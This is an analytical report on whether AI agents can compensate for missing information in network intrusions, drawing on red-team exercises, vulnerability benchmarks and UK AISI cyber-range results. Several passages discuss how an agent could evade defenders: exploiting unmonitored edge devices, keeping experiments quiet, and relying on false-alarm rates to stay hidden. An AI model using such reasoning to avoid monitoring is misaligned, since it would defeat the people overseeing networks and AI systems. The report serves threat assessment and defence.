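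The defenders missed some large signs. One afternoon, a bug in the team's software sent eight gigabytes of continuous traffic out of the network, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. Its monitoring also did not detect the team adding and removing firewall exceptions. After reaching its main objectives, the team tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder range of methods, but the defenders still did not notice.

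CISA gives several reasons why the intrusion went unnoticed. The target agency had too few controls for preventing and detecting intrusions, and it did not collect, keep or analyse its logs well. Bureaucracy and scattered teams slowed the defenders down. Detection also relied on known signs of earlier attacks, such as particular files, which the attacking team avoided reusing. Hutchins and colleagues had counted on intruders reusing their tools, but this team had the means to vary them. To see the full extent of the intrusion, the agency had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins.

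Missing credentials held the two teams back more than the defenders did. At the federal agency, the team fully controlled one part of the network for months but had no credentials to move from there into the Windows part. It eventually got in by tricking an employee instead. It then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts and hadn't been changed in more than eight years. In the 2022 exercise, a request for an additional passcode kept the team out of one target system. An earlier attempt on the same system, with what looked like a user's password, failed for reasons the team never learned. The team had a plausible plan for the other target, but the exercise ended before it could carry out the plan.

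Both teams inferred employees' email addresses from the organisation's naming pattern, and the team at the federal agency could also tell some accounts' level of access from their usernames. But the password file was found only by searching, and inference did not help with the passcode prompt in the 2022 exercise.

Two exercises are a small sample, and CISA may choose to publish the most instructive ones. A red team also faces no arrest if caught, so it can take risks that a spy would avoid, which makes its success at staying hidden more striking. Both teams stopped on schedule, so three and five months are minimums for how long they could have stayed. In another assessment, published that November (CISA, 2024), the team took over the login server of a different critical-infrastructure organisation and reached a dashboard for industrial equipment.

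### Patient skill or blind spots

Spies may stay hidden for months because they are good at hiding, or because they work in places where nobody keeps records. Mandiant's evidence partly supports both explanations. Mandiant describes four long, disciplined espionage campaigns in which the intruders posed as legitimate users and kept their access to some networks for years. They preferred stolen credentials and tools already on the network to their own malware, and one group erased records of its logins.

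In the longest-running cases, the intruders also chose places where they were hard to detect. A suspected Chinese group used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, often on edge devices such as routers and remote-access gateways, which sit between a network and the internet and usually cannot run endpoint protection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition of the same findings, gives an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days cannot reconstruct how such an intrusion began. CrowdStrike reports that 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing edge devices. Activity inside a network can also be poorly logged. At one of Mandiant's clients, all the cloud traffic from a compromised section appeared in the logs under a single address, so investigators could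 not tell which machine had sent it.

The CISA exercises are the best evidence that defenders' blind spots let intruders go unnoticed. If the teams had stayed hidden through skill, defenders should have noticed them when they stopped being careful, but neither organisation did. A Mandiant case also supports this explanation. A criminal group entered a company through malware disguised as ordinary software, stole a large volume of customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, a second group got in through the same supplier of access, and the defenders removed it within two hours. Mandiant credits the security team's heightened vigilance after the first attack. The second group may have been clumsier, but the defenders' increased attention probably explains much of the difference.

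Missing records explain less well why North Korean IT workers go unnoticed. Their median dwell time is the same as that of spies, but they log in with accounts their employers gave them, presumably on machines the company monitors like any other. Their activity is recorded, but it looks like ordinary work. More logging would not expose them unless someone also knew what to look for, and Mandiant notes that overloaded security teams sometimes close alerts in bulk without proper analysis.

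If human intruders stay unnoticed for a long time because they are patient and skilled, a more capable AI agent should be able to stay longer, since software can easily wait. But much of that skill is in behaving like the network's normal users, and the agent would have to observe them first. An agent that already works inside an organisation starts with the same advantage as the North Korean employees.

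If blind spots explain the long stays, intelligence matters less. On a machine that nobody monitors, a mediocre agent is about as likely to go unnoticed as a brilliant one, and both are at greater risk once the defenders start recording what happens there. An agent also needs little knowledge of the particular target to know where blind spots tend to be, because whole classes of edge device lack endpoint protection, and it can learn this from its training data. It can't tell from that data whether this organisation has already fixed the problem. It can't tell from the lack of a response either, because defenders who have noticed an intruder may choose to watch for a while.

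The evidence suggests that many intruders go unnoticed for long periods mainly because defenders have blind spots and don't pay close attention, though skill helps intruders find these gaps and avoid alerting defenders to them. This suggests that an agent would not need exceptional ability to go unnoticed in many present-day networks. It also means that human dwell times are a poor guide to how an agent would fare in a network where the records are complete and somebody reads them.

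## How much does extra information raise an AI agent's success?

One way to measure how much a fact helps an AI agent is to run the same agent with and without it. Several research groups have done this since 2024, mostly with software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owners did not intend. Usually the agent gets a description of the flaw in one run and only the target in another. No defenders are watching, so these experiments measure how much information helps when gathering it carries no risk.

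### Known flaws, with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could exploit 15 publicly known flaws in isolated copies of real software. Given the public description of each flaw, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 per cent). The agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory does not explain the high score. Nine weaker models exploited none of the 15 even with the descriptions, so the information did not help agents that lacked the skill to use it.

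Without descriptions, the GPT-4 agent correctly identified only five of the 15 flaws, and it exploited only one of those five. A description apparently helps an agent use a flaw as well as find it. The uninformed agent also took about as many actions as the informed one (21 against 24 on average), although it had the extra task of finding the flaw. Fang and colleagues suspect that it was reaching the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle at once. If so, part of the gap in success between the two agents came from a limit that is less strict in later models.

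*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents running on GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications. According to its results section, with up to five attempts, agents exploited at most 13 per cent of the flaws without a description of the flaw and 25 per cent with one. The paper's introduction, however, gives 13 per cent for runs with a description, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

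One of the three agents did better without the flaw descriptions. Zhu and colleagues explain that when it had none, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. The agent could have ignored the description, but it seems to have been unable to identify when that would help.

### Adding information by degrees

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that triggers a particular flaw and crashes the program. At level 0, the agent gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. Level 3 represents an attacker who studies a published fix before everyone has installed it.

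An agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws at level 0. At level 1 it succeeded on 9.4 per cent, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a public re-implementation of the test. Wang and colleagues found that the extra material at levels 2 and 3 raised success well above that.

The median description is 24 words long, while the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. Picking out one of those files takes about ten bits of information. But the code already contains the flaw, so a perfect reasoner would hardly need the description. Much of GPT-4.1's gain from level 0 to level 1 therefore reflects what it could have inferred from the code but didn't.

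The rest of the gain comes from how the test is scored. The description tells the agent which flaw it must trigger to pass. An agent at level 0 fails if it triggers a different flaw, even one that would also serve an intruder. When Wang and colleagues let agents look for any flaw in 431 projects, GPT-5 found 22 previously unreported flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave eight agents up to three attempts at each of 40 flaws for which organisations had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485. With no information about the flaw, the agents succeeded on 0 to 12.5 per cent. With the original discoverer's full report, they succeeded on 32.5 to 67.5 per cent. Telling the agents only the general class of weakness raised the total value of the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705.

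There are fewer than 1,000 such classes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an agent without the hint could make up for the missing information by using more computing time to try every class. Nothing in the test discourages this. Against a live target, each run could alert somebody, and that risk could far outweigh the benefit of finding the right class.

The agents that did best with the full report were not the ones that did best without it, so an agent's score with full information is a poor guide to its score without it. OpenAI's Codex agent running on the o3 model scored highest without the report, at 12.5 per cent, and reached 47.5 per cent with it. An agent running on Claude 3.7 rose from 5 to 67.5 per cent, and one running on GPT-4.1 rose from 0 to 55 per cent.

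| Test | Model | No description | Description or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws (2024) | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| CVE-Bench (2025) | GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| CyberGym (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| BountyBench (2025) | several | 0–12.5% | 32.5–67.5% |

Extra information raised the agents' success in every test, by a factor of about two to thirteen. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in what the tests count as success. CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage, through any flaw the agent can find, and a description of the flaw only doubles the score there. A real intruder can usually use any flaw too, so I expect the large gaps in tests of one particular flaw to exaggerate how much a description helps an attacker. The comparison is rough, because the tests also used different models and software.

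### Source code and the running system

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, has compared how well AI agents find flaws when they have a product's source code and when they see only the running system from outside. It sets its agents on open-source web applications with known flaws and records how many they miss. Ziegler (2026), XBOW's head of AI, reports in the post *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40 per cent of the flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18 per cent and GPT-5.5 missed 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than GPT-5 with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler declared the benchmark no longer useful.

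*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time, with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws, and 55 per cent fewer when both models had the source code.

XBOW also tested agents with only the code and no running system. This lowered their performance more than taking away the code did, even though the code alone was enough to find every flaw in the test. Mythos Preview did much worse, and the other models' performance fell further. XBOW sells testing on live sites, so the result suits its business, as Ziegler more or less acknowledges. It is still plausible, because the test counts a flaw only when the agent proves it can exploit it, and an agent with only the code has to guess how the system will respond. Ziegler adds that many real flaws are not visible in an application's code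 because they come from how somebody configured it or combined it with other software.

If this result holds outside XBOW's tests, the more useful source of information for intruders is also the one that can expose them.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer agents without extra information now beat older agents that had it. On XBOW's test, GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, did with it. For CVE-Bench, *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best earlier results as 25 per cent without a description and 30 per cent with one, and presents an agent that reached 37.5 per cent without one.

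It is harder to tell whether information has become less valuable to any one agent. On CVE-Bench, the gap between the best scores with and without descriptions of the flaws shrank from 12 percentage points for GPT-4o to 5 in the later results, but 5 points is only two flaws out of 40. The agent in *CyberEvolver* improved on the best human-designed agents by up to 10 points without descriptions and up to 12.5 with them, and the difference between those two gains is one flaw.

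XBOW's figures for Mythos Preview can show a better model gaining either more or less from source code, depending on whether the gain is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Opus 4.6 missed 20 per cent of flaws without the source code and 10 per cent with it. By XBOW's figures, Mythos Preview would then miss 11.6 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it. The source code would lower the miss rate by about 7 percentage points instead of 10, but it would eliminate 61 per cent of the misses instead of half.

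CyberGym's published scores don't settle how much extra information helps, because they mostly come from level 1, where the agent has a description of the flaw. The best result in the original 2025 paper was 22 per cent. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that this level is nearly used up as a test, since some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test itself, and that researchers should move on to testing agents on unknown flaws. Once agents with the description solve almost everything, only agents without it have room to improve, so the gap between them in percentage points will shrink whatever the reason for the improvement.

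AI agents still fail many tasks when they start without a known flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most medium and hard tasks remained unsolved. Neither model solved any tasks at the highest level.

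### Better inference or more attempts

Newer agents may need less information because they infer more from the same facts, or because they can make more attempts. The difference matters to defenders because they might notice an attempt but can't observe the agent's reasoning.

The cleanest evidence that inference can raise success without extra information comes from CyberGym. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at level 1 with minimal reasoning and then with a lot of it, keeping the information and the limit of 100 rounds of action the same. Its success rate rose from 7.7 to 22 per cent, nearly a threefold increase and about the same proportional gain as GPT-4.1 got from a description. The other models gained only modestly from extra reasoning.

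XBOW also limits its agents to 80 actions per flaw, so Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 can't come from taking more actions. In cases where an agent should give up, GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as earlier models. But one action can be a whole script, and a model may choose a few large steps over many small ones, so an agent that uses fewer actions doesn't necessarily send less traffic.

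More attempts also help. GPT-4's 87 per cent in 2024 was for the best of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded only 40 per cent of the time and cost $3.52 on average. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Ziegler says that cheaper models, given more time, now "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Half a year earlier, he says, this did not work because such a model would get lost on a long task. The benefit of extra time therefore depended on a certain level of ability.

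Repeating an attack has limits. *CyberEvolver* compares plain repetition with an agent that revises its own program after each failure. Going from four plain attempts to 16 raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The self-revising agent's success rate was 13.6 points higher than that of the 16 plain attempts, and it used less computing. An agent learns something about the target from a failed attempt, so the gain came from both collecting information and reasoning about it. I don't think the two effects can be fully separated here.

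Agents can also pool what they learn. In an Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop describes, agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws, while a group that shared information found 266. The group used about four times as much computing, so sharing and coordination probably account for a good part of the thirteenfold difference.

In all of these experiments, an agent that fails loses only time and money. That is realistic for an attacker practising on its own copy of a product, but not for one that has to learn from the target itself.

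### From single flaws to whole networks

Even the "uninformed" agents in these tests start with substantial information. CVE-Bench gives them the application's address and, for some goals, the administrator's username. BountyBench gives them the source code and, where relevant, working logins. Most importantly, they can count on the target having a flaw that somebody has already exploited. An intruder in an unfamiliar network can't assume this about any particular machine, and may spend its effort on one with no flaw to exploit.

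The missing facts are also the kind that intelligence should make up for most easily, because an agent can work out most of them from the code or by experimenting with the program. Zhu and colleagues set random passwords and forbade guessing them, which is sensible in a test of web flaws but excludes a kind of fact that reasoning cannot supply. These experiments also don't test whether an agent can tell which employee has access to a server or which credential is bait.

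An intrusion also takes several steps, and the chance of failure grows with each one. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes five steps in a row 59 per cent of the time and ten steps 35 per cent. Retrying or finding another route can improve these odds, but defenders may see each retry.

An attacker needs both to find a flaw and to develop an exploit for it, which Epoch AI, a research group, treats as separate tasks. In ExploitGym, a test that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes, the agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded in 39.5 per cent of cases. Even with the fact that the uninformed agents were missing, it failed most of the time because it lacked skill or some other fact.

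*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* therefore treats such scores as measures of capability, not estimates of how likely a real incident is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on single challenges and separately on simulated networks that require many steps.

The scores on single flaws could also understate how well agents would do in a real network, where a usable flaw on any one of many machines is enough to get in. An intruder may not have to discover a flaw, either. CISA's red team entered a federal agency through a known flaw that the agency had not patched, and an AI agent in that position could look up the flaw's public description.

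## How far do AI agents get in an unfamiliar network when nobody responds?

Tests on single flaws leave out most of an intrusion, because an intruder also has to move from one machine to the next. A cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, includes this movement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI agents on a series of increasingly difficult ranges. In three of them, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, no defenders respond, so an agent can explore freely.

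### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 machines in four zones. Its designers built in a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the results, describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. An agent starts with access to the network and has to steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate.

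AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its seven failed runs, Mythos therefore found its own way through about 18 steps on average, more than half of the route.

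A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. According to Epoch AI, some early tests of Mythos Preview used an internal version saved before the model was finished. That version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the released version was much stronger. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the newer one would still have done this much better by chance nearly one time in five.

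Small improvements in skill can make a large difference on a range with many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that succeeded at each one 96.3 per cent of the time would complete the chain in 30 per cent of its runs. Raising its success rate per step to 98.4 per cent would double that to 60 per cent. The real steps vary in difficulty, but this compounding helps explain why results can jump from one model to the next.

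Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps but has proved harder. The early version of Mythos Preview never completed it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI cautions that its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. No other model had done so before, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

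Both ranges lacked defenders and defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The planted route also helped the agents somewhat, since there was a fair chance that any weakness they found was part of it. In a real network, most oddities lead nowhere, and an intruder can spend days investigating one.

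### The effect of more computation

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and their number roughly indicates how much computation an agent uses. The Decoder describes an AISI chart in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, soon stops making progress, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber advance steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more.

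Extra computation helps only agents that are good enough to use it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already weaker than the best models when it came out. More runs probably would not have closed the gap, since *CyberEvolver* found that simply repeating an attack adds little.

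GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall like this could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. An agent would also stall if it never found one necessary fact, such as which machine accepts a certain password.

AISI's charts do not separate the tokens an agent spends thinking from those it spends exploring. Exploring carries no risk on a range without defenders, so these results probably overstate how much extra computation would help an intruder that has to stay hidden.

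### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

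Nobody planted an attack route through the network. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the test was meant to show whether models can find and exploit a path through such a network by themselves. The agents started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no credentials for logging in to it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they received this objective "and nothing else".

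OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reached it in all 11 runs that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 of 10 |
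| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. In May, AISI had already estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and added that the newest models were ahead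 of that trend.

The agents behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. When they met a well-protected service, they formed hypotheses about how it worked and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, AISI considers this behavior a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

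### What intelligence replaced

Most of the experiments on single flaws kept the agent the same and changed what it was told, whereas Zero Energy gave three models the same objective and the same lack of information about the network. The success rate went from zero to 100 per cent between one model and the next. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

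AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models, without human help, found attack paths that Zero Energy's designers had not intentionally placed. This is the strongest evidence so far that an intelligent agent can do without supplied knowledge. Nobody told the agents where the weaknesses were, and there might have been none, whereas the tests on known flaws always contained one.

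The agents still needed information about the network, and they had to get it by interacting with the network. AISI built the network itself, so the models cannot have learned its particular layout and settings in training. They used their intelligence to choose actions, interpret the results and decide what to try next. These runs fit Amodei's prediction that a capable AI would overcome a shortage of data by running its own experiments.

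GPT-5.6 Sol could experiment as freely as the better models but made no progress. Access to a network is therefore of limited use to an agent that cannot work out which experiments to run. The better models used the same access to learn about the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. GPT-6.2 Astra may have needed fewer experiments or thought faster between them.

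The objective also specified what the agents had to take over, so they did not have to work out which of the company's assets were valuable. A spy looking for a company's best research would have to do that first. AISI lists the agents' narrow goal among the limits of the test.

### The limits of the test

The most important limit is that Zero Energy had no person or AI system to monitor the network or respond to an attack. The successful agents had to cope with automated endpoint protection, but nobody read any alerts it raised. An agent could fail a hundred times in a row and still face the same network on its next attempt.

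A network where nobody responds is a fair model of some real networks, because the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations (how long an intruder was present before being detected) was about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. It is a poor model of the organisations that guard the most dangerous secrets, which are the most likely to have both a hardened network and people watching it.

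AISI also tested the models with their misuse safeguards switched off. Members of the public would have to get past those safeguards first, which affects who can carry out such an attack but not how well intelligence makes up for missing information.

Some of the network's protections were weaker than in a well-run company. AISI turned off some Windows security features, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. These gaps may have made the task easier, though the published results do not show how much.

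A misconfigured router in the range also helped the agents. It let them reach protected internal services without first taking over any outward-facing machine. They therefore skipped an early stage of the attack, and the results do not show whether they could have completed it. The misconfiguration alone was not enough for success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed. An ordinary corporate network probably contains several such mistakes, since experts spent five months building and reviewing this range and still left one in by accident.

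The network's size and tidiness could have helped or hindered the agents. It was small, had no real users and stood entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. It also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up over the years, and the agents in Zero Energy had to attack properly secured services. A larger, messier network would have given them more to find out, but also more careless mistakes to exploit, like the password file that helped CISA's team at a federal agency.

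AISI adds that agents might do better than these results show with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them.

Networks can also be hardened to different degrees. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its results, judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because the tests used different targets. Together they suggest that Zero Energy is better protected than most corporate networks but falls well short of the best protection available.

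AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can qualify in either of two ways. One is to attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal, which Zero Energy comes close to measuring. The other is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. Neither requires the model to stay unnoticed, so a model that is easily detected could still reach the level.

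### Free experiments

Scientists learn about things nobody can explain to them by forming and testing hypotheses. This method depends on being able to fail, because most hypotheses about an unfamiliar system are wrong. In Zero Energy, a wrong hypothesis took a little time and a few cents' worth of computation, and the agent still learned something from it.

A covert attacker cannot experiment freely, because any experiment on a watched network can alert the defenders. Experiments may be easier to notice than an intruder's other activities, because an agent has to send a service unusual requests to learn how it handles them. The human spies who stayed hidden for years mostly used valid credentials in ordinary ways.

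Invented numbers can illustrate how much the risk of discovery could matter. Suppose an agent runs one noticeable experiment every ten minutes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a response that ends the attack. A run of GPT-6 Astra's median length would then involve about 256 experiments and have an 8 per cent chance of success. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would involve 92 experiments and have a 40 per cent chance, and a run as short as the fastest would involve 32 and have a 72 per cent chance. A more capable agent would therefore gain a great deal from needing fewer experiments, but better monitoring could cancel the gain. If each experiment had a 5 per cent chance of bringing a response, the chance of success would fall to less than 1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 19 per cent for the fastest.

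A real intruder could run some of the Zero Energy experiments on its own copy of a commercial product without exposing itself. AISI's agents had no reason to take that precaution because experimenting on the target carried no risk.

The agents also had no reason to be discreet, and getting better at attacking does not seem to make a model better at hiding. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, with GPT-6 Astra, which always did. Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent for Sol, and 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94. On evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Irregular's tasks are only one measure of evasion, but scores near 50 per cent left plenty of room for improvement.

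### The response of the National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC, which had helped review Zero Energy's design, responded the day the results came out. Peter Haigh writes in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026) and advises organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

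This advice would limit what an intruder can learn and use from outside. Exposing fewer systems gives an agent fewer places to experiment, and installing updates quickly leaves less time to exploit publicly known flaws. Neither measure does much against an agent already inside the network, where the defence depends more on somebody noticing its experiments.

Real attackers have not needed the abilities that Zero Energy measured. A week before the results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used red-team software with either cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

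## What changes when defenders watch and respond?

A network can record everything an intruder does without anybody noticing the intrusion. These records are mixed in with those of ordinary work, so a detector first has to pick them out. A person or an AI system then has to believe the alert and act on it before the intruder has finished.

### Why most alerts are false

Because intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers produce a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million are hostile. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the hostile records and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the rest would give about 1,018 alerts a day, of which 18 would be real.

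Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is real. If *h* is the share of records that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags, the chance is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

The table applies this to three detectors in Axelsson's office.

| Hostile records caught | Harmless records flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
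|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes most alerts real, while catching every hostile record barely raises the share that are real. People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

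When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested how security staff react to false alarms. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Decoys largely avoid this problem because they raise almost no false alarms.

The base-rate problem helps a quiet intruder much more than a noisy one. If an AI agent left 5,000 hostile records in a day instead of 20, the first detector in the table would produce 4,500 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alerts would be real.

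AI can also help the defenders, because it can read every alert without getting tired. Suppose an AI system reviews the 1,018 alerts, recognises 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the false ones. It would miss two real alerts, but leave about 16 real and 10 false ones, which one person could check in a day. This assumes that the AI system's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

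A more capable model does not necessarily make a better defender. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which presents an AI defender, tested the simplest design, a language model that reads the raw logs. A network can produce hundreds of raw events a second, while an attack is a series of steps by one intruder over several minutes. A more capable model raised more false alarms than the smaller GPT-4o mini because it took in more events at a time, which gave it more noise to misinterpret. *BlueSTAR* therefore groups events by whoever caused them before a model sees them.

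### Agents that start inside

AISI has also tested agents on a staging copy of its own research platform, in a two-week exercise described in its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). The copy had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to read.

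They found a misconfiguration that nobody at AISI had known about. An attacker could exploit it in five steps to reach other users' data, without those users having to do anything. One model found the route for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to use credentials. AISI did not report whether those alerts would have come in time to stop the attack. A staging copy probably has less ordinary activity than a live platform, which makes unusual behaviour easier to spot.

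The agents had less information to find because they started inside. They did not have to find a way in or obtain a first password, and some of their exploring was within a researcher's rights. But they could not learn from their access about a misconfiguration that the platform's owners did not know about, so they had to discover it by experiment.

Access to internal documents did not remove the need for that experiment either. AISI also had a model review the platform's private source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit. Some reports described problems that other code already prevented. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time, even though it had looked the least demanding.

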